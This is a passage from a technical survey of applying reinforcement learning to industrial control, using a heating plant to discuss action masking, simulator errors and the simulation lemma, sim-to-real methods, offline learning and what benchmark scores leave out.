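Results have improved since then. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports a method that had an episode violation rate of 0.48 per cent on a car-driving task and earned 7 per cent less reward than a competing method, whose violation rate was 6.56 per cent. Reward alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing an algorithm. *CAPSULE* (2026) found that one Lagrangian method earned more than its rivals because it broke the constraints.

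Scores at the end of training also don't show violations that happened earlier. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, Tomilin and colleagues found that three of four constrained methods exceeded the budget during training, although all four finished within it. Averaged across the whole run, P3O's excess was larger than the budget itself. The PID version of the multiplier reduced violations during training but finished within budget less often than the plain version.

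*CSPO* (2026) measures how often a method breaks its limit after the first 30 per cent of training. This is useful for comparing algorithms, but it leaves out the early period, when an untrained policy is likely to do the most damage. In two of Tomilin and colleagues' navigation tasks, every method they tracked broke the limit noticeably, because a policy had to discover which behaviour was unsafe before it could avoid it. Operators of a heating plant cannot let a controller learn this way.

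### Action masking

Masking can enforce a minimum running time as well as block a boiler that is out of service. Suppose each boiler must run for at least 30 minutes, or ten decisions, after it starts. Boiler 1 started at 6:00, and at 6:12 the policy network produces a raw score, or logit, for each switch pattern. The usual softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. Masking first sets the logits of the forbidden patterns to minus infinity, so that their exponentials are zero, and then renormalises the rest:

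$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{m(a,s)\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m(b,s)\, e^{z_b}},$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of action *a*, and $m(a,s)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one.

| Boilers running | Logit | Ordinary probability | Masked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2 | 51% | 0 |
| Boiler 1 only | 0.4 | 23% | 71% |
| Boiler 2 only | 0.1 | 17% | 0 |
| Both | −0.5 | 9% | 29% |

The mask cuts the probability that the policy stops boiler 1 too early from 68 per cent to zero. It works from the first day of training, and no one has to choose a penalty for early stops. The ETA factory's controller uses the same technique to keep its combined heat and power units running for at least three hours.

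Huang and Ontañón proved that masking is compatible with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the usual gradient formula applies to the masked policy. If the policy chooses action *a*, the gradient for each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'(a \mid s)}{\partial z_b} = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi'(b \mid s).$$

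For a forbidden action both terms are zero, so its logit receives no update from that state. The training code must also use the masked probabilities when it computes the gradient. If the policy chooses "boiler 1 only" with a probability of 71 per cent but the update is computed with 23 per cent, the gradient is for a different policy. On the largest map in the strategy game, this mistake raised the share of the training budget needed to solve the task from 18 to 49 per cent.

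The benefit of masking grows with the number of invalid actions. On the largest map, the controller had to select a unit from 576 positions, usually only two of them valid. PPO with masking reached a score of 40 on every map, while none of the penalties for invalid actions produced a score above 1 on the three largest. Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025), in *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, found a similar effect in a simulated recycling plant, where the controller sorts material and chooses when to press it into bales. Masking raised every learned controller's score from negative to positive. A simple rule-based controller still beat them all, although each learned controller had only 100,000 training steps.

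A network trained with masking does not learn to avoid forbidden actions, because they receive no gradient. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training punishes a permitted action with a bad outcome more than a forbidden one. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. The mask therefore has to stay in place for as long as the policy is in use. If a software update removes it, a controller that had been working well could start short-cycling a boiler.

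The policy also needs the information that determines the mask. The heating plant's observation shows whether a boiler is running but not for how long, so the same observation can come with different masks. The critic then gives the same value whether the boiler is allowed to stop in three minutes or in 27. Adding each boiler's running time to the inputs solves this, and the ETA controller's inputs include it.

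### What a mask cannot express

A mask can enforce rules about actions, but the 85 °C limit applies to the state of the tank. To mask every action that would overheat the tank, the software must predict the next temperatures, which is what a safety filter does. A mask also cannot help if the building suddenly stops drawing heat and every action leads to a violation.

Standard masking also works only on discrete actions, according to *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It therefore cannot cap a continuous setpoint at 70 °C during a pump repair. For a single interval like this, the engineer can rescale the policy's output. Disconnected intervals are harder, such as two safe ranges of motor speed separated by a resonance.

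Rules can also conflict. Suppose the tank reaches 84.9 °C when boiler 1 has run for only 12 minutes. The running-time rule forbids stopping the boiler and the temperature rule forbids leaving it on, so the mask removes every action. The engineer has to rank the rules beforehand. Here the temperature limit should come first, since one short run does little harm to a burner.

A mask can enforce a limit over time, such as ten starts a day, but only crudely. The software can count starts and block the eleventh, provided the count is one of the policy's inputs. The policy could still use all ten by noon, and only the reward can teach it to spread them out.

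All this assumes that someone has written correct rules. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns the mask along with the policy. Violations fell to almost zero by the end of training but were more frequent at the start, while the mask was still inaccurate. A minimum running time is usually in the manufacturer's manual, so the controller doesn't need to learn it through violations.

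### Rapid switching and wear

A simulated boiler does not wear out. If the simulator also omits the gas wasted by each restart, switching a burner at every decision does not reduce the policy's reward. On a real boiler, that would mean 240 starts a day, and a burner built for 60,000 starts would last 250 days.

The clearest evidence on this problem comes from a laboratory helicopter, a beam whose pitch depends on the voltage applied to two motors. In *The Crucial Role of Problem Formulation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Krau and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on a simulation of it with the library's default settings and changed only how the task was formulated. The controller sets a voltage between −24 and 24 V every tenth of a second, and the reward is minus the distance from the target angle. In the original version, each episode lasted 80 seconds, started from the same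 position and followed the same sequence of targets. None of the ten training runs brought the average error down to 4° within a million steps.

The new version scaled inputs and actions to between −1 and 1, varied the targets and starting positions, and made episodes much longer. All ten runs now reached 4°, after 40,000 steps on average. Most of the improvement came from scaling, which alone brought every run of the original version to 4°. Scaling the actions mattered more than scaling the inputs, probably because the library's default policy starts with a standard deviation of 1. That is only one volt on the original scale but covers much of the range after scaling. A setpoint between 55 and 80 °C also needs to be scaled.

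The improved controller averaged 21.5 V out of a possible 24, regularly throwing the motors from one extreme to the other. Engineers call this bang-bang control. It can look excellent in simulation, but on hardware it can overheat and damage motors. Schäfer and colleagues therefore subtracted a smoothness penalty from the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t - 0.25\;\mathrm{sd}(a_{t-9}, \dots, a_t),$$

where sd is the standard deviation of the scaled voltage over the last second. The average voltage fell to 4.3 V, while the error barely changed, from 3.05° to 3.08°. The violent switching had gained almost nothing.

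They then trained this version from scratch on the physical helicopter. It reached the 4° target within 200,000 steps (about five and a half hours), with an error of 3.58° and an average of 3.9 V. This is encouraging, but it was a single run on a small device, and they measured voltage, not wear. Low voltage can also result from poor tracking, as in the original version, which averaged only 2.8 V because it barely followed the target.

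A weighted penalty suits wear better than it suits a safety limit, because wear is a cost that the operator can trade against others. If a replacement burner costs 3,000 and lasts 60,000 starts, each start costs 0.05. The reward can deduct that amount per start, and the policy may reasonably start a boiler more often when that saves enough gas. For a valve that moves continuously, it is better to penalize the size of each movement. Either penalty should be modest, since a policy that avoids all movement will respond too slowly to a sudden demand for heat.

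Results from the ETA factory show that a minimum running time does not replace a penalty for starts. In 90 simulated days, the learned controller ran the heat and power units for an average of 4.4 hours per start, above the three-hour minimum, while the rule-based controller averaged 15.6 hours. The learned controller had lower operating costs in the simulation, so it gave up longer runs for savings elsewhere, as a weighted reward allows. On the real plant, the averages were almost equal, at 10.8 and 11.2 hours. That test lasted three days and the learned controller used only one of the two units, so its average is based on six or seven runs at most.

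The learned controller also switched the storage tank frequently between charging and discharging, both in simulation and on the plant. The reported running times do not appear to count this switching. The controller kept temperatures stable but did not shift production to hours with favourable electricity prices, which is the main financial reason to have storage. Lademann and colleagues attribute this failure to missing price and demand forecasts, the reward weights, and a discount factor that gave too little weight to later savings.

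## Errors in the simulator and ways to reduce them

Even with price forecasts and better reward weights, the ETA factory's policy would still have been trained in a simulator, and no simulator matches its plant exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) calls this mismatch the reality gap. It distinguishes this from the performance gap, which is the difference between the rewards a policy earns in simulation and in reality. The performance gap is the one that affects the operator, and its size depends on what the policy does as well as on how accurate the simulator is.

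### Where simulators go wrong

Real friction varies with speed and surface, and parts stick, slip and bend. Most simulators replace these effects with a few constants because detailed contact physics takes too long to compute, as *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains for robot hands. The heating plant also has friction, in the pipes and valves that determine how much water flows through each boiler.

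Real actuators also respond more slowly than simulated ones. Many robot simulators apply the commanded torque instantly, while real motors lag and have dead zones. A gas burner is slower still, since it may blow air through the combustion chamber before it lights. Suppose a boiler delivers no heat for its first 90 seconds and the simulator omits this delay. The simulated heat is then double the real heat for a three-minute run, but less than 1 per cent too high for a three-hour run. A policy trained in this simulator learns that short runs work much better than they do.

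Part of that delay comes from local control logic. Lademann and colleagues report that manufacturers often don't provide details of their controllers' logic or of how components behave. Robot makers likewise keep filters and rate limits inside closed motor firmware. An engineer may discover only on site that a boiler won't restart within five minutes of stopping.

Even an accurate simulator becomes inaccurate as the plant ages or its owner adds equipment. Each change can require updating the simulator, retraining the policy and searching again for good training settings.

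Numerical shortcuts cause errors even when the equations are right. Suppose a boiler's water is at 60 °C and approaches a setpoint of 72 °C with a time constant of two minutes. After three minutes it should be at 69.3 °C. Euler's method, the simplest way to integrate the equation, multiplies the initial rate of change by the whole step and gives

$$60 + \frac{180}{120}\,(72-60) = 78\ \text{°C}.$$

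Eighteen steps of ten seconds give 69.5 °C, but take eighteen times as much computation as a single step. Plants that combine slow heat flow with sudden switching produce stiff equations, which force many solvers to take very small steps. Lademann and colleagues note that training therefore takes a lot of computation, and searching for good training settings takes even more.

### Why training seeks out the errors

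Training can exploit a simulator's errors, because an error that favours the policy raises the reward just as well as good control does. A fixed controller encounters such errors only by chance. Suppose 100 policies would all have the same gas bill on the real plant, and the simulator's estimates of those bills have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The policy with the lowest estimated bill will then look about 5 per cent cheaper than it is. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 policies, and it can keep adjusting a policy to exploit the same error further.

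For *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues built both a real four-legged robot, modelled on Gymnasium's Ant task, and a simulator of it. In early experiments, a policy learned rapid, jerky leg movements that carried the simulated robot forward and earned a high reward but did not propel the real one. The simulated contact between feet and floor was at fault, so they adjusted its softness and damping until rapid motor commands no longer made the simulated robot slide.

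Building simulators have similar faults. *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (Shieh and Fu, 2026) describes one in the simulator used for the Smart Buildings Challenge, a control competition. The simulator charged for boiler gas according to the hot-water setpoint but supplied heat according to the actual tank temperature, so a controller could heat the tank, lower the setpoint and receive unbilled heat. Even the competition's PID baseline benefited, and its score on one set of buildings worsened by 5.6 per cent when Shieh and Fu corrected the billing.

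Policies can also exploit idealised actuators in a simulator. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), the policy that scored highest in simulation used bang-bang control, and its performance dropped sharply on the real hydraulic machine.

Simple physical checks can expose some of these faults. On the heating plant, the heat from burned gas must equal the sum of the heat delivered, the heat lost and the change in stored heat. If a new policy yields an unusually low gas bill, the engineer should check that balance before trusting the saving.

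### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a result from 2002, limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. Fix a policy, and let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that the plant moves from state $s$ to $s'$ under it. Let $\hat P$ be the simulator's version. Assume that the simulator has the correct rewards, all between 0 and $R$, and that in every state

$$\sum_{s'} \left|P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

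This sum is the L1 distance. It counts misplaced probability twice, once as a shortfall in one next state and once as an excess in another, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$ means that the simulator misplaces at most half a per cent of the probability.

The policy's value on the plant, $V$, and in the simulator, $\hat V$, each equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward. Adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum \hat P V$ then gives

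$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} (P - \hat P)\,V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P\,\big(V(s') - \hat V(s')\big).$$

The sum containing $P - \hat P$ is the error from one wrong prediction. All values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$. Since $P - \hat P$ sums to zero over $s'$, subtracting the midpoint $R/(2(1-\gamma))$ from every $V(s')$ does not change the sum. The shifted values are at most $R/(2(1-\gamma))$ in absolute value, so the sum is at most $\varepsilon R/(2(1-\gamma))$.

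The other sum averages the value differences at the next states, so it cannot exceed $D$, the largest difference in any state. Therefore

$$D \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 49.5 and the highest possible value is 100. A simulator that misplaces half a per cent of the probability at each step could therefore misestimate a value by almost half of that maximum.

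Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the true worst case is smaller. The argument above lets the simulator misplace another half per cent at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ after $t$ steps. With correct rewards, their limit is

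$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)},$$

or 33.1 for the same numbers. A simple example reaches it exactly. The real system stays for ever in a state that pays 1 per step, while the simulated one has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing.

Both limits compare the same policy's performance in the simulator and on the plant. If an engineer optimises a policy in the simulator, its performance on the plant can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice either limit, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the chosen one.

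The lemma shows that small errors can add up, especially over long planning horizons. With the heating plant's $\gamma$ of 0.999, the original bound is 4,995, which exceeds the maximum possible 1,000 and so rules out nothing. Lobel and Parr's bound is 833, so it rules out only values between 833 and 1,000.

The lemma gives a worst-case bound on the error, not a prediction of its size. It assumes the worst error in every state, always in the most harmful direction, whereas many real errors cancel or barely matter. The L1 distance also ignores how close the predicted state is to the real one. If the plant always moves to 70.2 °C and the simulator always predicts 70.1 °C, the error is harmless, but the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, because the two distributions do not overlap.

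A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the worst error with an average over the states the policy visits in the simulator. The average is closer to what an engineer needs, since an error at 20 °C hardly matters if the tank never gets that cold. But training changes which states the policy visits, so a simulator accurate enough for the old controller may not be accurate enough for the new one.

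### System identification

System identification, or calibration, fits the simulator to measurements. The engineer records the plant under its existing controller, replays the same commands in the simulator and adjusts the unknown parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_t \left\| \hat s_t(\theta) - s_t \right\|^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the measured state and $\hat s_t(\theta)$ the simulated one. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) describes this procedure for office buildings. Some parameters are easier to measure directly. To find the stiffness of a robot's motors, Lupu and colleagues stood one leg on a kitchen scale, pushed the joint down in small steps and recorded the force.

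Calibration takes engineering time, and fitting parameters can't add a mechanism that the simulator lacks. A learned correction to the simulator's output can sometimes reproduce the missing mechanism's effect, but only for conditions covered by its training data.

Different parameters can also fit the same data. If the logs cover only hours when a boiler was running, a simulator in which the boiler produces 100 kW and the tank and pipes lose 5 kW fits as well as one with 98 kW and 3 kW. But after ten hours with the boiler off, their predictions of the stored heat differ by 20 kWh, or nearly 3 °C in a 6,000-litre tank. Parameters that end up at the edge of their permitted range, as several did in the ETA factory's model, are a warning sign of missing physics or bad measurements.

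A simulator can predict one step ahead accurately and still be far off after many steps. An error of 0.01 °C per step would be too small to see on most thermometers, but if it is always in the same direction, it adds up to 4.8 °C in a day. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this effect in neural networks that predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Models trained to predict one step ahead had smaller one-step errors than models trained on longer sequences of their own predictions, but their errors after two seconds were 2.6 times as large.

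Even a simulator that predicts better over several steps doesn't guarantee a better policy. Singh retrained 18 copies of a published simulator on new data. All predicted more accurately than the original at one and eight steps, yet 13 produced policies that failed in a separate physics model. These tests used one robot, one gait and no hardware, so they don't establish how often this happens elsewhere. They do suggest comparing a known controller's whole behaviour in the simulator with its behaviour on the plant, which was among the more promising checks tested.

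Calibration can also continue while the controller is in use. Shieh and Fu's controller plans with a simple thermal model of each room. It estimates the model's starting coefficients from the floor plan and corrects them after every five-minute step, using the difference between predicted and measured temperature changes. On three sets of simulated buildings, removing both the floor-plan estimates and the corrections worsened the score by 20 to 42 per cent, while removing only one worsened it much less.

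The floor-plan formula did not transfer to a second simulator. In one heating test there, the controller without corrections used 39 per cent more energy than the full version and caused 2.5 times as much discomfort. The formula had greatly overstated heat loss through the outer walls, and this controller had no way to correct the error.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy on many versions of the simulator. At each `reset`, the program draws a new set of parameters $\xi$ from chosen ranges, and the algorithm maximises the average return:

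$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right].$$

For the heating plant, $\xi$ might contain a boiler output between 80 and 105 per cent of its rating, an ignition delay of up to three minutes and a thermometer error of up to ±2 °C. A policy can no longer exploit an exact ignition delay, because the delay keeps changing.

Domain randomisation can make a crude simulator useful. Antonova and Cruciani (2017), in *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, trained a robot to let an object pivot in its grip, a task that depends on friction. Their simple simulator, which modelled friction as uncertain, produced better policies for the real robot than high-fidelity simulators. Aljalbout and colleagues list domain randomisation among the methods behind robots that manipulate objects with their hands, walk on four legs and win drone races.

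The drawbacks are slower training and a more cautious policy. If a thermometer may read 2 °C too low, a policy without memory has to keep the tank about 2 °C further below its limit, which loses 14 kWh of storage. A policy with memory can lose less by inferring the error from how the tank responds.

Randomisation fails when the ranges leave out the real fault. If the real boiler refuses to restart for five minutes and no simulated boiler does, varying output or delay won't prepare the policy for it. The policy with the highest mean return may also still fail badly in rare cases, for example by saving gas on 19 simulated plants and overheating the twentieth. Training partly on the simulated plants with the worst returns reduces this risk, but makes the policy more cautious again.

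### Residual policies

A residual policy corrects an existing controller instead of replacing it. On the heating plant, the rule-based controller would choose a setpoint and the policy would add a limited correction:

$$T_i = T_i^{\text{rule}}(o_t) + \delta_i(o_t), \qquad |\delta_i| \le 3\ \text{°C}.$$

The engineer sets the policy's last layer to zero before training, so the plant at first behaves as usual. Training then changes only the correction $\delta_i$. If the policy learns something false from the simulator, the setpoint is wrong by at most 3 °C. An on/off command can't be adjusted by a small amount, but the policy can shift the temperatures at which the rule starts and stops a boiler.

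This requires a faithful copy of the existing controller in the simulator, including its timers and overrides. The cap also limits the benefit, because a correction of 3 °C cannot make a controller that never stores heat overnight start doing so.

It also matters which signal the policy corrects. If the policy adds its correction to the output of a PI loop, the integral term treats the correction as a disturbance and gradually cancels it. The two controllers may then make increasingly large corrections in opposite directions. Correcting the setpoint avoids this, because the PI loop then tracks the corrected setpoint.

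### Learning from demonstrations and logs

Offline reinforcement learning trains on recorded operating data and needs no simulator. The simplest way to start is imitation, in which the network learns to reproduce the recorded action for each observation. LIFT's database controller began this way. Imitation alone seldom beats the controller that produced the data, so offline algorithms also estimate $Q$ from the recorded rewards and use it to search for better actions.

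That search can exploit errors in the critic much as ordinary training exploits errors in a simulator. Suppose the old controller always used a setpoint of 70 °C, which has a value of −400 in some state. A setpoint of 78 °C has a true value of −402, but the critic has no data on it and estimates −395. The maximum in the Q-learning target then selects −395. A policy learning on the plant would try 78 °C and get data that corrects the estimate, but an offline algorithm never collects that data.

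Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. Another approach is to train several models of the plant on the logs and subtract their disagreement from the reward. Singh tested a disagreement measure of this kind on the ANYmal simulator. It ranked the prediction errors well but badly understated their size. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. An engineer could use the measure to steer a policy away from unfamiliar states, but not to set a safety margin in degrees.

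The logs take little extra work to collect if the plant already records them. But a rule-based controller takes the same action whenever the readings are the same, so its logs rarely show what a different action would have done unless someone has deliberately varied the setpoints.

Poor demonstrations can also worsen a policy that later learns from its own experience. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) tested SAC on a simulated building. Filling its replay buffer with data from a poor fixed schedule raised the final energy cost by 4.7 per cent, from $35.51 to $37.18 a day.

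Controllers trained offline have been used on real equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER, which chose setpoints for the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. Its developers trained it offline because exploration in a working building is expensive and unsafe.

### Fine-tuning on the plant

Fine-tuning takes a policy trained in simulation or on logs and continues training it on the plant. It is the only one of these methods that directly tests new actions on the real system, and it carries the most risk because the results of those actions are not known in advance.

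Ordinary exploration settings are too risky for a boiler room. If the policy draws setpoints from a Gaussian with a mean of 70 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, it will choose a setpoint above 78 °C about 11 times a day. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 °C practically eliminates such setpoints, but the policy then learns only about setpoints close to the ones it already uses. Random switching is worse, because a single bad start wears the burner and forces the plant to run for a minimum time.

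Lupu and colleagues had to limit exploration even though their robot was built to withstand it. SAC normally starts by taking random actions, and they shortened this period from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly to avoid damage. On the heating plant, 2,000 steps would mean more than four days of random boiler commands. The robot learned to walk from scratch within 80 minutes, in about 40,000 steps, which would take 83 days on the heating plant.

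Fast hardware can make learning without a simulator practical. In *SEAR* (2026), an AI agent learned within 2.5 hours to type more than five digits a second with a real robot hand. But practice wore through the gripper pads of another robot in the project. Many failures in the project's tests came from limits or rules that the agents had adopted during practice, typically after a single incident, and never rechecked. A heating policy could similarly stop using a boiler permanently after one failed ignition.

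Fine-tuning may also fail to remove biases that the controller learned in the simulator. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that unlearning them can take millions of further interactions and is sometimes impossible. A controller that makes only 480 decisions a day therefore needs a good policy before fine-tuning starts. During fine-tuning, it should explore only when the tank is far from its limits and an operator is present.

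### Why transfer is easier for robots

The Open Ant also shows how well simulated training can work. Using SAC without domain randomisation, Lupu and colleagues trained thousands of policies in the corrected simulator, each for 400,000 steps, equivalent to 13 hours. They then chose about ten policies with simulated speeds between 13 and 23 cm per second and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes without further training. All of them made the robot walk in the right direction.

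The simulator was less reliable for choosing among policies. The fastest policy in simulation came only sixth on the real robot. Lupu and colleagues could find this out in an afternoon, because the robot makes 5,000 decisions in ten minutes of walking. On the heating plant, a controller takes more than ten days to make that many. Comparing ten policies with tests of that length would take over three months, and each policy would face different weather.

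Short tests let a robotics team repeat the cycle of training a controller, testing it and correcting the simulator many times. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes this cycle as the dominant way to put learned controllers on robots. It also warns that teams can become dependent on one simulator and limit their research to what it simulates well.

A robot's own body is also well suited to simulation. Its masses and lengths are easy to measure, sensors record every joint angle, and the equations of rigid-body motion are well established. Graphics processors can simulate thousands of robots at once. A manufacturer can also use one model for every robot of the same design, whereas nearly every boiler room has its own pipework, control code and pattern of demand. Robots lose much of this advantage when they handle soft or slippery objects, because contact is hard to model.

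A robot's mistakes usually show within seconds, and a policy that acts many times a second can correct them before they grow. But if the heating plant stores too little heat overnight, the shortage may not appear until morning, more than a hundred decisions later. The policy also needs a high $\gamma$ to plan that far ahead, and the simulation lemma's bound is weakest when $\gamma$ is high.

Gazi and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where the algorithm can train extensively, on the real system or in an accurate simulator, and where the problem changes little afterwards. A walking robot on a laboratory floor meets both conditions, but a heating plant usually has a less accurate simulator, and its tenants, fuel prices and equipment all change while the policy is in use.

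## What benchmark scores measure and leave out

Comparing ten policies on the heating plant would take over three months, so an engineer who has to choose a learning algorithm relies mostly on benchmark scores. To produce a score, a researcher trains the algorithm in a simulator, runs the resulting policy for a number of test episodes and averages the total rewards. Training is partly random, so careful researchers repeat it with several random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the network's starting weights and the random actions it tries. With *M* seeds and *N* test episodes per seed, the score is

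$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_{m,n},$$

where $G_{m,n}$ is the total reward, usually undiscounted, in episode *n* under the policy from seed *m*. The score measures how well an algorithm learns when it has plenty of trials and its mistakes damage nothing.

### What an average hides

Suppose an engineer tests two policies on 100 simulated winter days. Policy A loses 192 reward points every day for the gas it burns. Policy B loses only 185, but on one day it leaves the building without hot water for an hour and loses another 20 points for each of the 20 time steps in that hour. B averages −189 per day and A averages −192, so B has the better score.

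Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest reporting two things alongside the average. The first is the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst episodes. For the worst 1 per cent of days, it is −585 for B and −192 for A. The second is each part of the reward separately, so that the operator can weigh the saved gas against the cold hour.

Averaging reward over the steps in a run can give a higher score to a controller that fails early. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) tested controllers that balance a pole on a cart while a disturbance pushes it. The score was the average reward per step, and a run ended early if the controller failed. Under strong disturbances, SAC sometimes scored higher than the other controllers because it failed so quickly that its runs contained few bad steps.

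The score also leaves out the reward lost during training, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure with a version of regret:

$$\frac{1}{R^*}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(R^* - R_i\right).$$

Here $R^*$ is the average return of the best final policy, $R_i$ is the return in training episode *i*, and *K* is the episode at which the algorithm reaches roughly that level. If the first 100 episodes average half of $R^*$, the regret is 50 episodes' worth of reward. In a comparison of two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, final returns differed by less than 1 per cent on three of four tasks, but DMPO's regret was almost ten times as large. On a plant, that difference would mean far more days of poor control.

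Tuning adds trials that rarely show in a score. An engineer who tries 40 combinations of settings with five seeds each, at a million steps per run, uses 200 million steps, equivalent to more than 1,100 years of decisions on the heating plant. The published learning curve may show only the last five runs.

### Nine obstacles, separately and together

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the Real-World RL Suite, which adds practical difficulties to existing simulated robot tasks. It grew out of a list of nine challenges:

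1. learning on the live system from few samples
2. unknown and possibly long delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
3. large numbers of state and action variables
4. constraints that the policy should never, or only rarely, violate
5. hidden state, including plants that change or behave randomly
6. several objectives, or poorly specified ones
7. computing actions quickly enough
8. learning offline from logs
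9. policies that operators can understand

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021) kept the list in the journal version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. The suite has tests for every item except the last, how understandable a policy is, because they found no simple way to score it.

Both algorithms trained for 30,000 episodes with each of five seeds, and the reported returns are averages over the last 100 episodes. In one experiment, delaying observations or actions by up to 20 steps lowered returns, and longer delays lowered them more. Delayed rewards did much less harm: on every task except the hardest, a walking humanoid, it took a delay of about 100 steps to lower the return significantly. When rewards are late, the policy still has current information about the state, which it lacks when observations are late.

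Another experiment combined the difficulties. The easy level delayed actions and observations by three steps each and rewards by ten. It added a little noise, gave sensors a 1 per cent chance of freezing or dropping out for a step, varied one physical property of the robot between episodes, and added ten meaningless inputs. Taken one at a time, difficulties of this size had left returns close to their best. Together they had a much larger effect on D4PG, as these average returns show (the maximum is 1,000):

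| Difficulties | Cart-pole | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did even worse on the humanoid, where its score fell from 788 to about 1 at the easy level. Testing each difficulty alone would therefore have greatly overstated performance. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used general-purpose algorithms with no special method for handling delay or faulty sensors, so the table doesn't show how well a controller designed for these conditions could do.

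Researchers have since tested remedies for several of the nine challenges separately, such as Anokin and colleagues' skip connections for delay and Tomilin and colleagues' use of Lagrangian multipliers for constraints. In the 2020 tests, mild difficulties badly hurt performance when combined, so the gains from these remedies may not add up when a controller faces all the challenges at once.

### Tasks modelled on industry

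*ContainerGym* (Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the Real-World RL Suite because adding noise to a simulated walking robot does not make it resemble an industrial plant. Several groups have instead built tasks around industrial problems.

One of the earliest came from Siemens. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, drew on the company's experience with gas and wind turbines. The policy adjusts three controls while an outside setpoint, comparable to the load on a power station, changes how the system responds. The reward is $-c - 3f$, where *c* is consumption and *f* is fatigue, and settings that reduce operating cost increase fatigue. The current cost $\theta_t$ affects the measured consumption only through a delayed and blurred version,

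$$\theta^c_t = \tfrac{1}{9}\theta_{t-5} + \tfrac{2}{9}\theta_{t-6} + \tfrac{3}{9}\theta_{t-7} + \tfrac{2}{9}\theta_{t-8} + \tfrac{1}{9}\theta_{t-9},$$

so the effect of a change peaks seven steps later, which would be 21 minutes on the heating plant. Much of the state is hidden, and the noise grows with consumption. Hein and colleagues wanted to match the difficulty of real plants without copying any particular one. Their Industrial Benchmark is therefore a good test of memory and planning, but its scores can't predict savings on a turbine.

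ContainerGym is modeled more closely on a real site, a waste-sorting plant. Pendyala and colleagues used the plant's data to set the simulator's parameters. Material flows irregularly into 5 or 11 containers, and fewer processing units turn it into products. The controller decides when to empty each container. Emptying at the wrong volume wastes effort, and an overflow stops the plant. The right action is usually to wait, so the important decisions are rare.

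Pendyala and colleagues also tried an easier version with as many processing units as containers. The best policy is then simply to empty each container at its ideal volume, but none of the three algorithms they tested (PPO, DQN and TRPO, an older relative of PPO) learned it. A naive rule that empties a container within one unit of its ideal volume did much better, with about 90 per cent of its positive rewards at least 0.75 out of a possible 1. PPO emptied containers far too often, on more than 30 per cent of steps compared with 17 per cent for the rule. A low total score would not have revealed that fault, so ContainerGym also plots the volumes at which a policy empties each container.

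The safe-control-gym suite, from Angela Schoellig's laboratory at the University of Toronto, makes it easier to compare learned and conventional controllers. It supplies the equations of motion that model-based controllers need, includes several such controllers, and counts constraint violations during both training and testing. It can also disturb the commands, the sensor readings or the physics. Glossop used its cart-pole task to compare PPO and SAC with two methods that train against an adversary pushing the pole. Plain PPO coped best with sudden, sustained disturbances, even though the two adversarial methods were meant to be robust. A version of PPO with a safety layer did badly even without disturbances, because the layer could enforce only one constraint at a time and the task had two.

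### Gym4ReaL

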